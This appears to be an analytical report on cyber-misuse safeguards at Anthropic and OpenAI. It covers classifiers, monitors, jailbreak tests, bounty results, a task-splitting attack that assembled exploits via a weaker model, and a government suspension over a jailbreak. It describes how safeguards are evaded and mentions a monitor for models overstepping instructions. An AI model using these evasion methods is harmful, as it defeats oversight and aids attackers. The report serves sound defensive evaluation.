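| Probe alone | 990 | 49,950 | 1 in 51 |
| Classifier alone | 950 | 19,980 | 1 in 22 |
| Probe, then classifier | About 940 | 999 | About 1 in 2 |

Adding the classifier to the probe lets through about 50 more malicious conversations but blocks nearly 49,000 fewer legitimate ones. The combined system is also affordable because the classifier runs on only 50,940 conversations instead of a million. The classifier alone would stop about as many attackers as the combined system, but it would block twenty times as many legitimate users and cost far more to run.

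The drawback is that a malicious conversation escapes if either stage misses it. In the example, the probe misses 10 and the classifier about 50. A perfect probe would raise the total blocked only to 950, so blocking more than that would require a better classifier.

In this example, as with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions, the average is much lower than the rate for security workers. The combined system blocks only 0.1% of legitimate conversations. But if 20,000 of those conversations are security work and the probe flags every one, the second-stage classifier, with its 2% error rate, blocks 400 of them, or one in 50. It blocks roughly one in 1,600 of the rest. The real gap is probably wider, because the classifier is likely to make more mistakes on security work than on flagged conversations that have nothing to do with security.

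### What the user gets after a block

Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 withholds more capability on tasks where the gap between the two models is larger. The gap is very large for finishing exploits. In the Firefox 147 test, Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its extra safeguards, wrote full exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 of the 16 flags, and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56.

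The two models differ very little at reproducing known flaws. On CyberGym, Opus 4.8 succeeded on the first attempt at 78.1% of the 1,507 tasks, and Mythos 5 at 83.8%. Someone who wants to reproduce a published flaw would lose very little by falling back to Opus 4.8, the older model, if it didn't refuse the request.

These scores measure what the models can do, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards that may limit what an ordinary user gets. But those safeguards are weaker than Fable 5's. An automated attacker still got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of Anthropic's offensive test tasks. The fallback therefore does more to prevent misuse of the newer model's additional abilities than to prevent cyber misuse in general.

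This approach will become harder to maintain as the fallback models improve. Fable 5.1 also falls back to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 was already available. If Anthropic had used Opus 5, flagged users would have reached a model that writes full Firefox exploits in about half its attempts when its safeguards are off.

### How OpenAI's detectors differ

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers, its equivalent of Anthropic's probe, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. OpenAI says that model family's safeguards are meant to place barriers along the whole chain of an attack, so that someone who completes one step still cannot cause severe harm.

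In Astra, activation classifiers have two jobs. Some help to recognise the topic of a conversation, alongside an updated version of the text classifiers that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. If either kind flags the conversation, it goes to what OpenAI calls the safety reasoner, the slower model that judges the response. This first stage should therefore miss less than either kind alone, but it also raises more false alarms, which the reasoner has to filter out.

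The other job is to trigger the pause in Astra's answers while a separate check runs. OpenAI pauses answers only in higher-risk uses, presumably because pausing is disruptive. Pausing limits how much of a harmful answer reaches the user, whereas a detector that judges only finished responses has to hold back the whole answer or risk acting too late.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model. The clearest difference between their systems is that OpenAI's stops the response after a confirmed detection, while Anthropic's usually passes the conversation to a weaker model. Stopping the response gives an attacker less help but also leaves a legitimate user without an answer.

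OpenAI runs another monitor on Astra to catch the model itself overstepping its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. This monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it can pause or end a conversation. It runs while the agent works instead of checking each action in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

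How well the monitor can intervene also depends on how a customer connects to the model. Some requests through OpenAI's Responses API contain nothing that links them to one another. The monitor still checks these requests and can alert the customer, but it cannot combine them into one record of the task or automatically pause the conversation. The older Chat Completions API does not have this monitor, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time through that API.

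### How much the detectors catch when nobody hides

The easiest test for a detector to pass uses requests whose purpose is undisguised. Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards on 410 ExploitBench attempts, five for each of the 41 flaws in each of two settings. The safeguards flagged 407 (99.3%), after an average of 27 of the 300 turns allowed.

The detection rate is excellent, but the delay is surprising because ExploitBench tells the model to build an exploit, so a detector that reacted to the stated goal would fire at the start. Fable 5's safeguards seem to respond to evidence that builds up during the work. 10a Labs, which tested them for Anthropic, similarly found that the classifiers detected a broader pattern of activity once enough pieces had appeared together, rather than risky keywords alone.

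In 27 turns, the model could read the patch, locate the faulty code and write an input that triggers the flaw. Most of the difficult work on a V8 exploit would still remain, but 27 turns might be enough to complete an exploit for a simpler flaw. Some of the offensive tasks that Anthropic uses in other tests require only a few tool calls. The user can keep whatever the model produced before the flag and continue with another model. When Fable 5 hands the conversation to Opus 4.8, the weaker model may also be able to build on Fable 5's work.

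An average can also hide late detections. If the safeguards detected nine attempts in ten at turn 10, the rest could have run for 180 turns and the average would still be 27. The number of capability flags the model had captured when the safeguards intervened would be more informative than the number of turns, because it would show how close each attempt had come to a working exploit.

Other Anthropic tests suggest the delay depends on the task. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5.5's standard safeguards stopped every attempt at its first prompt. Multistage operations may be easier to recognise from the opening request than work on a single flaw in a browser component. The safeguards may also have improved between the two models.

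Anthropic also measured recall directly, in the test of harmful requests on which Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score. A perfect score does not show that the classifiers would catch every harmful request, even of the kind tested. As a rule of thumb, if a detector catches all of *n* independent examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For example, a detector that caught all of 300 examples could still miss about 1% of such requests.

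Test examples can also come from cases that a detector already catches. For a separate test of searches for software flaws, Anthropic used real traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and a language model had sorted, so the test excluded any conversations the probes missed. If the blocking system misses similar conversations, the test would overstate its recall. The test still revealed differences between models, because Sonnet 5's safeguards failed to catch all of the forbidden searches in compiled binaries.

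OpenAI's test set for its misuse monitor is harder in principle. It combines borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour the company has not yet seen in use. Experts checked the examples. Investigators can contribute cases the monitor missed, so the set is less likely to contain only what the monitor already finds. OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor performs comparably to GPT-5.5.

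OpenAI's tests of defensive work give firmer numbers for Astra's safeguards as a whole. Without Daybreak Blue, the verified access for defenders, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit and 7.4% of red-teaming tasks. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92% and 76.9%. The model was the same in both cases, so the standard safeguards must have stopped most of the work it could do.

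OpenAI wants defenders to be able to complete these tasks, so the same result also shows how much legitimate work the safeguards block. Astra's safeguards block nearly every direct request for a proof of concept from unverified users, including people who only want to know whether a flaw in their own software is dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as strict, completing 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks without Daybreak Blue. Astra's better refusals could add very little on direct requests like these, because the older model's safeguards already stopped almost all of them.

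## Testing whether the safeguards can be broken

A detector that catches nearly every undisguised request may still miss an attacker who hides his purpose. To test their safeguards, developers build automated attackers, pay people to attempt jailbreaks and give outside experts access before release. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that about 100,000 attempts in a public competition had produced no universal jailbreak of safeguards much like Fable 5's. But experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, often within hours. Anthropic's safeguards may be stronger, but the tests also differed in who attacked, what access they had and what counted as success.

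### How a safeguard test works

The tester needs tasks that the model could complete without the safeguards. Otherwise, a failed attack might only show that the model lacks the skill. Anthropic therefore tested Fable 5's safeguards on tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete. These tasks involve ransomware, known flaws, writing worms (programs that spread by themselves) and breaking into a target system. Some take long sessions.

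The tester also has to state the attacker's budget, because a safeguard that stops someone who tries once may not stop someone who tries for a week. The budget can be a number of conversation turns, hours of expert work or an amount of computing. The attacker's access also matters, because an attacker who can return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, or see how the classifier labelled each message, learns much faster than one who only sees that the request failed.

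The last requirement is a reliable way to check success. In the version of the test that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1, each task runs in a self-contained environment and has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a directory of files. A program then checks whether the attack achieved the goal, so malicious code that looks convincing but doesn't work does not count as a success. The attacker also gets no credit if the model explains most of an attack and then stops. A test that counts any harmful answer would find more successes against the same safeguards.

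### Automated attackers

Anthropic's automated attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. It has up to 400 turns to direct the target model through one of the shorter tasks. When a safeguard blocks it, it can go back or start again, and it can break the task into smaller pieces. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their ordinary safeguards, but 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses.

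Letting the attacker go back and retry a blocked turn makes the test much harder for the safeguards. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially. Suppose each turn of a 50-turn task has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of completing the whole task without a block is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. But an attacker who can retry only the turn that failed needs about 56 attempts on average (50 ÷ 0.9). OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest if a block ends the session, or if the developer notices the repeated attempts and acts on the account.

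The 5% figure could overstate the risk, because the attacking model can usually do these tasks itself and might include parts of its own solution in its instructions, making Fable 5 appear to have done more than it did. The figure could also be too low, since a real attacker may have more than 400 turns, a stronger model or a human expert's judgement. It also presumably excludes what the attacker could get from Opus 4.8 after a fallback.

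Anthropic revised the test for Fable 5.1, removing two tasks and adding seven. It also monitored for attempts to escape the test environment and used a newer model to catch attackers that cheated on the success check. The current tasks include stealing data, controlling a compromised machine remotely and self-replicating. Anthropic ran the test eight times on each of Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found the two Fable models about equally robust.

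Fable 5.1 blocks less legitimate security work than Fable 5 did at launch, so if its safeguards resist the same attacker equally well, they have become more precise. Repeating the test eight times reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't show how the safeguards would do against an attacker who tried different approaches.

Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions to attack AI models, tested Fable 5.1 on tasks it had written independently, using its own automated attacker trained on strategies from those competitions. In 24 scenarios involving a file with a known flaw, the attacker got the model to identify flaws and sometimes to write an input that demonstrated one, both of which Anthropic allows. The attacker never obtained a working exploit. In a separate test of 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, it got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

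OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws. With the external blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

That comparison is useful because some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task, so the attacker gets an answer of little value. This one barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model still solved 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, its success rate fell to 0%. The stronger safeguards worked against this jailbreak, but the 0% is not an estimate of how often a new one would succeed.

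### What people achieved against Fable 5

Anthropic and Gray Swan ran two bounty programmes, which paid people for successful jailbreaks. Participants in the private programme attacked Fable 5, while those in the public one attacked Opus 4.8 protected by the same classifier and a similar probe. Anthropic also hired several testing companies, which mostly worked on the protected Opus 4.8. It gave the AI Security Institute the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards.

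| Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single questions, then some multi-step agentic work |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
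| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Not stated | No task completed |

The bounty figures cover the period up to 5 June 2026, four days before Fable 5's release. Participants could use extra tools and other models, as long as the target model did all the key intellectual work. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and the attackers had to tailor each jailbreak to its task.

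The public total is less impressive when measured in time. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. Many were probably quick variations on the same idea. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. In the private competition, identity checks and a short schedule also limited the number of attempts.

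A bounty that pays only for success also gives people a reason to stop when the target is hard. Anthropic seems to have run into this problem, since it continued the private programme by paying red-teamers by the hour, partly to keep them engaged. Some of the 2,000 failures may come from people who gave up before they learned enough to succeed.

The AI Security Institute made more progress in less time. Within a few hours, its red-teamers developed a jailbreak that got the model to give harmful answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

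The institute stressed that these were interim results and that it had spent much of the time adapting its methods to long agentic tasks. It therefore warned against using the number of hours to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models.

The institute's early success would not have counted in the bounty, where participants had to get the model to complete a task. That explains part of the contrast between the institute's few hours and the public's 1,000, and skill probably explains much of the rest. Another Anthropic partner, which the company does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of its harmful single questions. The institute got answers to such questions by developing its own jailbreak. Fable 5's safeguards seem to stop people who copy known jailbreaks but only slow down experts who can invent new ones.

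Trajectory Labs' results also suggest that persistence helps attackers. The company found one approach that got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the approach on an earlier version of the safeguards, and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Its jailbreaks for simpler tasks did not work on other tasks. The company then spent about five days on an automated method that the AI Security Institute had published in February. The method produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on agentic tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

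ALICE couldn't complete any of the tasks, but it found that the safeguards were inconsistent about marginal dual-use requests. This inconsistency is also a problem for legitimate users, who can't predict which requests will work.

Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on how "withstand" is defined. They let through answers to single questions within hours, but they mostly prevented the completion of long tasks for at least two days. Long tasks matter more for cyber misuse, because someone who gets one harmful answer still has to carry out the attack. But an expert attacker could benefit a great deal from a few good answers about the step he is stuck on.

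### The institute's jailbreaks of OpenAI's models

The AI Security Institute had clearer success against GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including in multi-turn agentic sessions. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times but misconfigured the version it sent back, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

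OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers, and says the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. It does not say whether anyone successfully retested the institute's jailbreak on that version. So at launch, there was only weak public evidence that OpenAI had fixed the most serious known problem.

The institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired them after each. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model complete long tasks in finding flaws and developing exploits. The experts often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public cyber benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

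Unlike a criminal, the testers could read the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer, and they saw the classifiers' labels in real time. They could therefore see why an attempt failed and adjust the next one. A criminal would have to guess, so the same jailbreak would probably take longer.

OpenAI had good reasons to give the institute so much access: it wants to find as many weaknesses as possible before release, and determined criminals may have months to make up for what they cannot see. But because of that access, the results are better evidence of whether jailbreaks exist than of how long an ordinary attacker would need to find one.

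Starting on 3 June, four private organisations with similar access tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch, but the institute's repeated success suggests that many other jailbreaks remained. OpenAI's monitoring system caught only 80.6% of the cases in a deliberately difficult cyber test, even though no one was trying to evade it, so attackers had weak spots to look for.

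Fable 5's safeguards were probably stronger than GPT-5.6's, but the evidence is weak. The same institute got GPT-5.6 to carry out long agentic tasks but could not reliably do so with Fable 5. However, it had only a short time with Fable 5 before release, was still adapting its methods and had not finished. Anthropic also blocked a wide range of legitimate requests at that point, so some of any extra protection came from restrictions that also hindered defenders.

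Counts are also hard to compare because the companies use the word "universal" differently. Anthropic uses it for a jailbreak that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. In its work with private testers, OpenAI first applied it to a jailbreak that produced forbidden output on multiple examples, then used longer tests to see which of these jailbreaks mattered. A jailbreak could pass OpenAI's first check and still be too narrow for Anthropic's definition. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak was broad by either standard, at least on the requests OpenAI supplied.

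There is less public evidence of this kind about Astra. OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. But the company's safety overview doesn't report how many hours any attacker needed to jailbreak it, and Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from prompts aimed at older models.

Judging by their titles, no posts on the AI Security Institute's blog up to 26 October 2026 report a safeguard test of Astra, GPT-5.6 or Fable 5. Its posts on Astra deal with other questions, such as whether Astra attacks systems outside its assigned scope and whether it can break into a simulated network. The institute's findings on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 appear in the developers' system cards.

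### What zero successes prove

The private bounty's 2,000 failed submissions are good evidence, but they leave room for a jailbreak. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 2,000 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰. The rule of thumb that the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n* comes from finding the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

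(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.15%

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, the probability of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

A system that withstands 2,000 attempts could still have a 78% chance of breaking in the next 1,000. The true success rate per attempt could be far lower, or even zero, but the test is too small to establish that. With no universal jailbreak in 100,000 public attempts, the upper bound on the rate falls to about 0.003%, and at that rate it would take another 50,000 attempts to reach the same 78% chance. For Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions, the bound is about 3%.

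These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but people attacking a safeguard reuse ideas. Suppose the 2,000 submissions were 40 approaches, each tried 50 times with small changes, and that an approach either works or doesn't. The test would then contain only 40 independent trials, and up to 7% of approaches could work without it being surprising that all 40 failed.

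Attackers also learn something about what the safeguards detect each time they are blocked, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. The AI Security Institute's work on Fable 5 followed this pattern. The institute got the model to answer single questions after a few hours, and to carry out several steps of agentic work after about two more days. If a test ends before the attackers have learned enough, their failure rate is a poor predictor of what would happen in the following week.

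Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, any attacker who has a working copy may succeed on almost every attempt until the developer repairs the safeguards. The average success rate from before the discovery no longer applies to that attacker. Repairs lower the success rate again, so even a correct estimate soon goes out of date.

Testers may also differ from the attackers a developer is worried about. The private bounty's participants had passed identity checks and were working for a reward, under rules about tools and access. In the same month that Anthropic reported the participants' failures, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, although other models could also do the tasks they had it perform.

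A developer could estimate how many jailbreaks remain unfound by comparing what separate teams find. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same method works roughly for jailbreaks. If two teams each find 10 jailbreaks and 8 are found by both, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 8, or about 12, so few remain unfound. If only one is found by both, the estimated total is 100.

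Teams that think alike will find the same jailbreaks, so this method tends to underestimate the total. Even so, the estimate would be more informative than knowing that a developer has fixed every jailbreak reported to it. OpenAI had four private teams testing GPT-5.6 but did not publish how much their findings overlapped.

### What the time to a jailbreak means

Hours of expert work are a better measure of a safeguard's strength than the number of attempts, because they reflect how much effort an attack takes. By that measure, safeguards have improved. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that the time needed to break some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although testers eventually broke every system. He finds that a model's general ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and he attributes the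 gains to engineering effort. Davies was discussing harmful tasks in general, so the times for cyber tasks could differ.

Six or seven hours may still not be much protection. A criminal group can easily spend a day finding a jailbreak, and it only has to do so once. If the group shares or sells the jailbreak, later users need hardly any skill or time. The time needed to find a jailbreak therefore matters mainly in comparison with how long the developer takes to notice and fix it.

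Suppose a skilled team is always looking for a jailbreak and needs *F* hours to find one, and the developer repairs it *R* hours after that. The team can then get past the safeguards for this share of the time:

*R* ÷ (*F* + *R*)

If the team takes 6 hours to find a jailbreak (*F*) and the developer takes 24 hours to repair it (*R*), the team has a working jailbreak 80% of the time. If finding one takes five days, the share falls to 17%. This calculation is crude because each repair may make the next jailbreak harder to find, or may block only one version of the last one. But it shows why a developer whose safeguards fail within hours cannot rely on quick repairs alone.

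In tests, *R* is short because the red-teamers report what they find. In real misuse, a criminal will keep a jailbreak secret for as long as possible, so *R* includes the time until the developer discovers it from logs or from a victim. Anthropic promises to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public, but that promise doesn't cover how quickly it would find a secret one.

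A report of how long a jailbreak took also needs to describe the attacker. The institute's experts have broken many systems, and for GPT-5.6 they could see the safeguards' reasoning. A novice might need weeks or never succeed. Outside testers who return for each OpenAI release also learn more about the company's safeguards over time, so faster jailbreaks could mean that the safeguards have weakened or that the testers have improved.

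### Eleven candidate breaks of Fable 5.1

Testers and developers can disagree about whether an attack succeeded, even when they have a clear record of it. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent the model more than 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in all 11, the model had done only work that Anthropic's policy allows.

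In one case, the model had found a flaw and patched it. In the other 10, the red-teamers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as repairing a flaw and testing the repair, or explaining a type of vulnerability. They did not show Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal in these cases. When they did state the goal, the safeguards blocked them.

Six of those 10 sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the red-teamers got one with the help of a weaker model. In three of these four, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which concerned Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them. The weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

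Anthropic's judgement is consistent with the rule it had set for the bounty in June, which requires the target model to do all of the key intellectual work. In this case, the second model supplied the critical steps. Without such a rule, testers could claim a jailbreak whenever an attacker found a use for an ordinary answer, and no useful model could pass the test.

But the judgement fits less well with Anthropic's own automated test, in which Anthropic deliberately lets the attacker complete a task by dividing it into smaller pieces, because real attackers could do the same. An attack can still be harmful when each piece of it is allowed. If a developer excludes every case in which the individual requests comply with its policy, it will exclude the attacks that a classifier is least able to recognise.

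The classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to, blocking the stated goal and allowing the permitted work. To stop these attacks, they would have had to infer a goal that never appeared in the conversation or link separate conversations. The wider system might still have failed, because the developer could in principle have noticed that the same people were asking for related pieces. A red-team exercise, where misuse is expected, provides little evidence of whether the developer would have noticed.

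To close this route, Anthropic would have to block repairs, tests of repairs and general explanations of vulnerabilities, which are among the most useful things the model does for defenders. Attackers would lose very little if the flaws had been public for years, because they could find the same material elsewhere. The case for a stricter policy would be stronger if the material concerned a flaw that only a model like Fable 5.1 could exploit.

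The test's main weakness is that the exploits were for documented flaws, so getting one does not show that Fable 5.1 gave the attacker anything new. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. This is plausible, especially for Log4Shell, but Anthropic did not report a trial in which the red-teamers spent the same 74 hours with the weaker model alone. If they had succeeded as often that way, Fable 5.1's contribution would have been close to nothing, whereas failure would have made the four exploits look much more like a real break, regardless of whether the policy allowed each request.

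Tasks that older models can do help show that a block, not a lack of skill, stopped an attack, but they are poor at showing what an attacker gains when the block fails. A test could also include tasks that Mythos 5.1 can do and older models usually can't, such as the full Firefox exploits that Opus 4.8 rarely completes. If attackers could finish those tasks using Fable 5.1 and a weaker model together, but not using the weaker model alone, the safeguards would have let through a dangerous ability, even if each individual answer had followed the rules.

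## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Little depended on Anthropic's decision that the eleven possible breaks of Fable 5.1 did not count, but a similar question had mattered much more in June 2026, when the US government learned that researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. The government's response took the model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it.

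### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and two claims of a jailbreak soon followed. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed on X to have obtained useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted screenshots and an alleged copy of the model's internal instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. Anthropic publishes these instructions and does not try to stop people from extracting them.

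The other claim came from Amazon's researchers and reached officials privately. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. CNAS and Anthropic both trace the government's action to the Amazon finding, and neither mentions Pliny. Amazon's report was about software vulnerabilities, while Pliny's post covered several kinds of dangerous information.

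On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to provide the Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. The order did not bar Americans, but they also lost access because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities.

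Lutnick cited a 2018 law that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach a foreign military intelligence service. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter cited possible use of the models by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia.

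Mayer Brown's lawyers found the order new in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had long held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. As Mayer Brown describes them, neither of the order's legal grounds requires a jailbreak to reach a minimum severity before the department can act.

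Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) summarises the company's statement of 12 June, in which it said that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new model releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

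On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models, because only approved organisations had Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, at the government's request.

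Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an added classifier. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, this followed security commitments from Anthropic. Its published pledges include giving the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, notifying officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick warned he could reinstate the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

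### What evidence the two sides published

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from using Mythos 5's ability to write exploits. Officials could not immediately know whether a technique that worked on a few tasks would work on many. If it did, attackers could have used it to build exploits that would remain useful after Anthropic repaired the safeguards.

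The government published little to show that this risk was real. CNAS reports that the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny this. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not needed a review by other departments. He gave no test results in the exchange S&P Global describes, but he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that assesses models.

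On 18 June, four members of Congress had requested the technical evaluations behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

Anthropic addressed that last question with a comparison to weaker models, all of which could produce the one exploit demonstration. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris as saying that the Amazon researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. If so, they did not show Fable 5 discovering an unknown flaw in software that people actually use, which supports Anthropic's view that the findings were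 minor. The public reporting that Mayer Brown summarises was more alarming, since it described a way to unlock the model's ability to discover zero-days and write working exploits.

However, the comparison covers only what the researchers obtained. It doesn't show whether the technique could also have gotten the model to do tasks too hard for weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its published results cover only the tasks in Amazon's report.

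The best evidence that the original safeguards were adequate is Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of a government body's opinion, so it is weaker evidence than a published evaluation would be. If it is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had alarmed officials. In hindsight, the suspension looks out of proportion to the jailbreak. The decision was harder on 12 June, when Anthropic itself had received only what it called "verbal evidence".

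### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
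|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that other tools can already provide | Expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
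| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | A technique that is already public |

Assessors consider hacking skill when they score capability gain, and skill with language models when they score ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if its output would help experts as well as novices, and lower if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick it out. For ease of weaponisation, assessors assume that the attacker already knows the jailbreak technique.

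Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, so that each is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic does not explain in detail why it adds the scores, but addition suits a scale like this, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(gain × breadth × ease × availability) = log gain + log breadth + log ease + log availability

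Under this reading, a jailbreak's severity rises by the same amount whether it works on ten times as many tasks or reaches ten times as many attackers. Adding points could give a useless jailbreak a score just for being easy and public. Anthropic avoids this by stopping the scoring and rating the jailbreak CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero.

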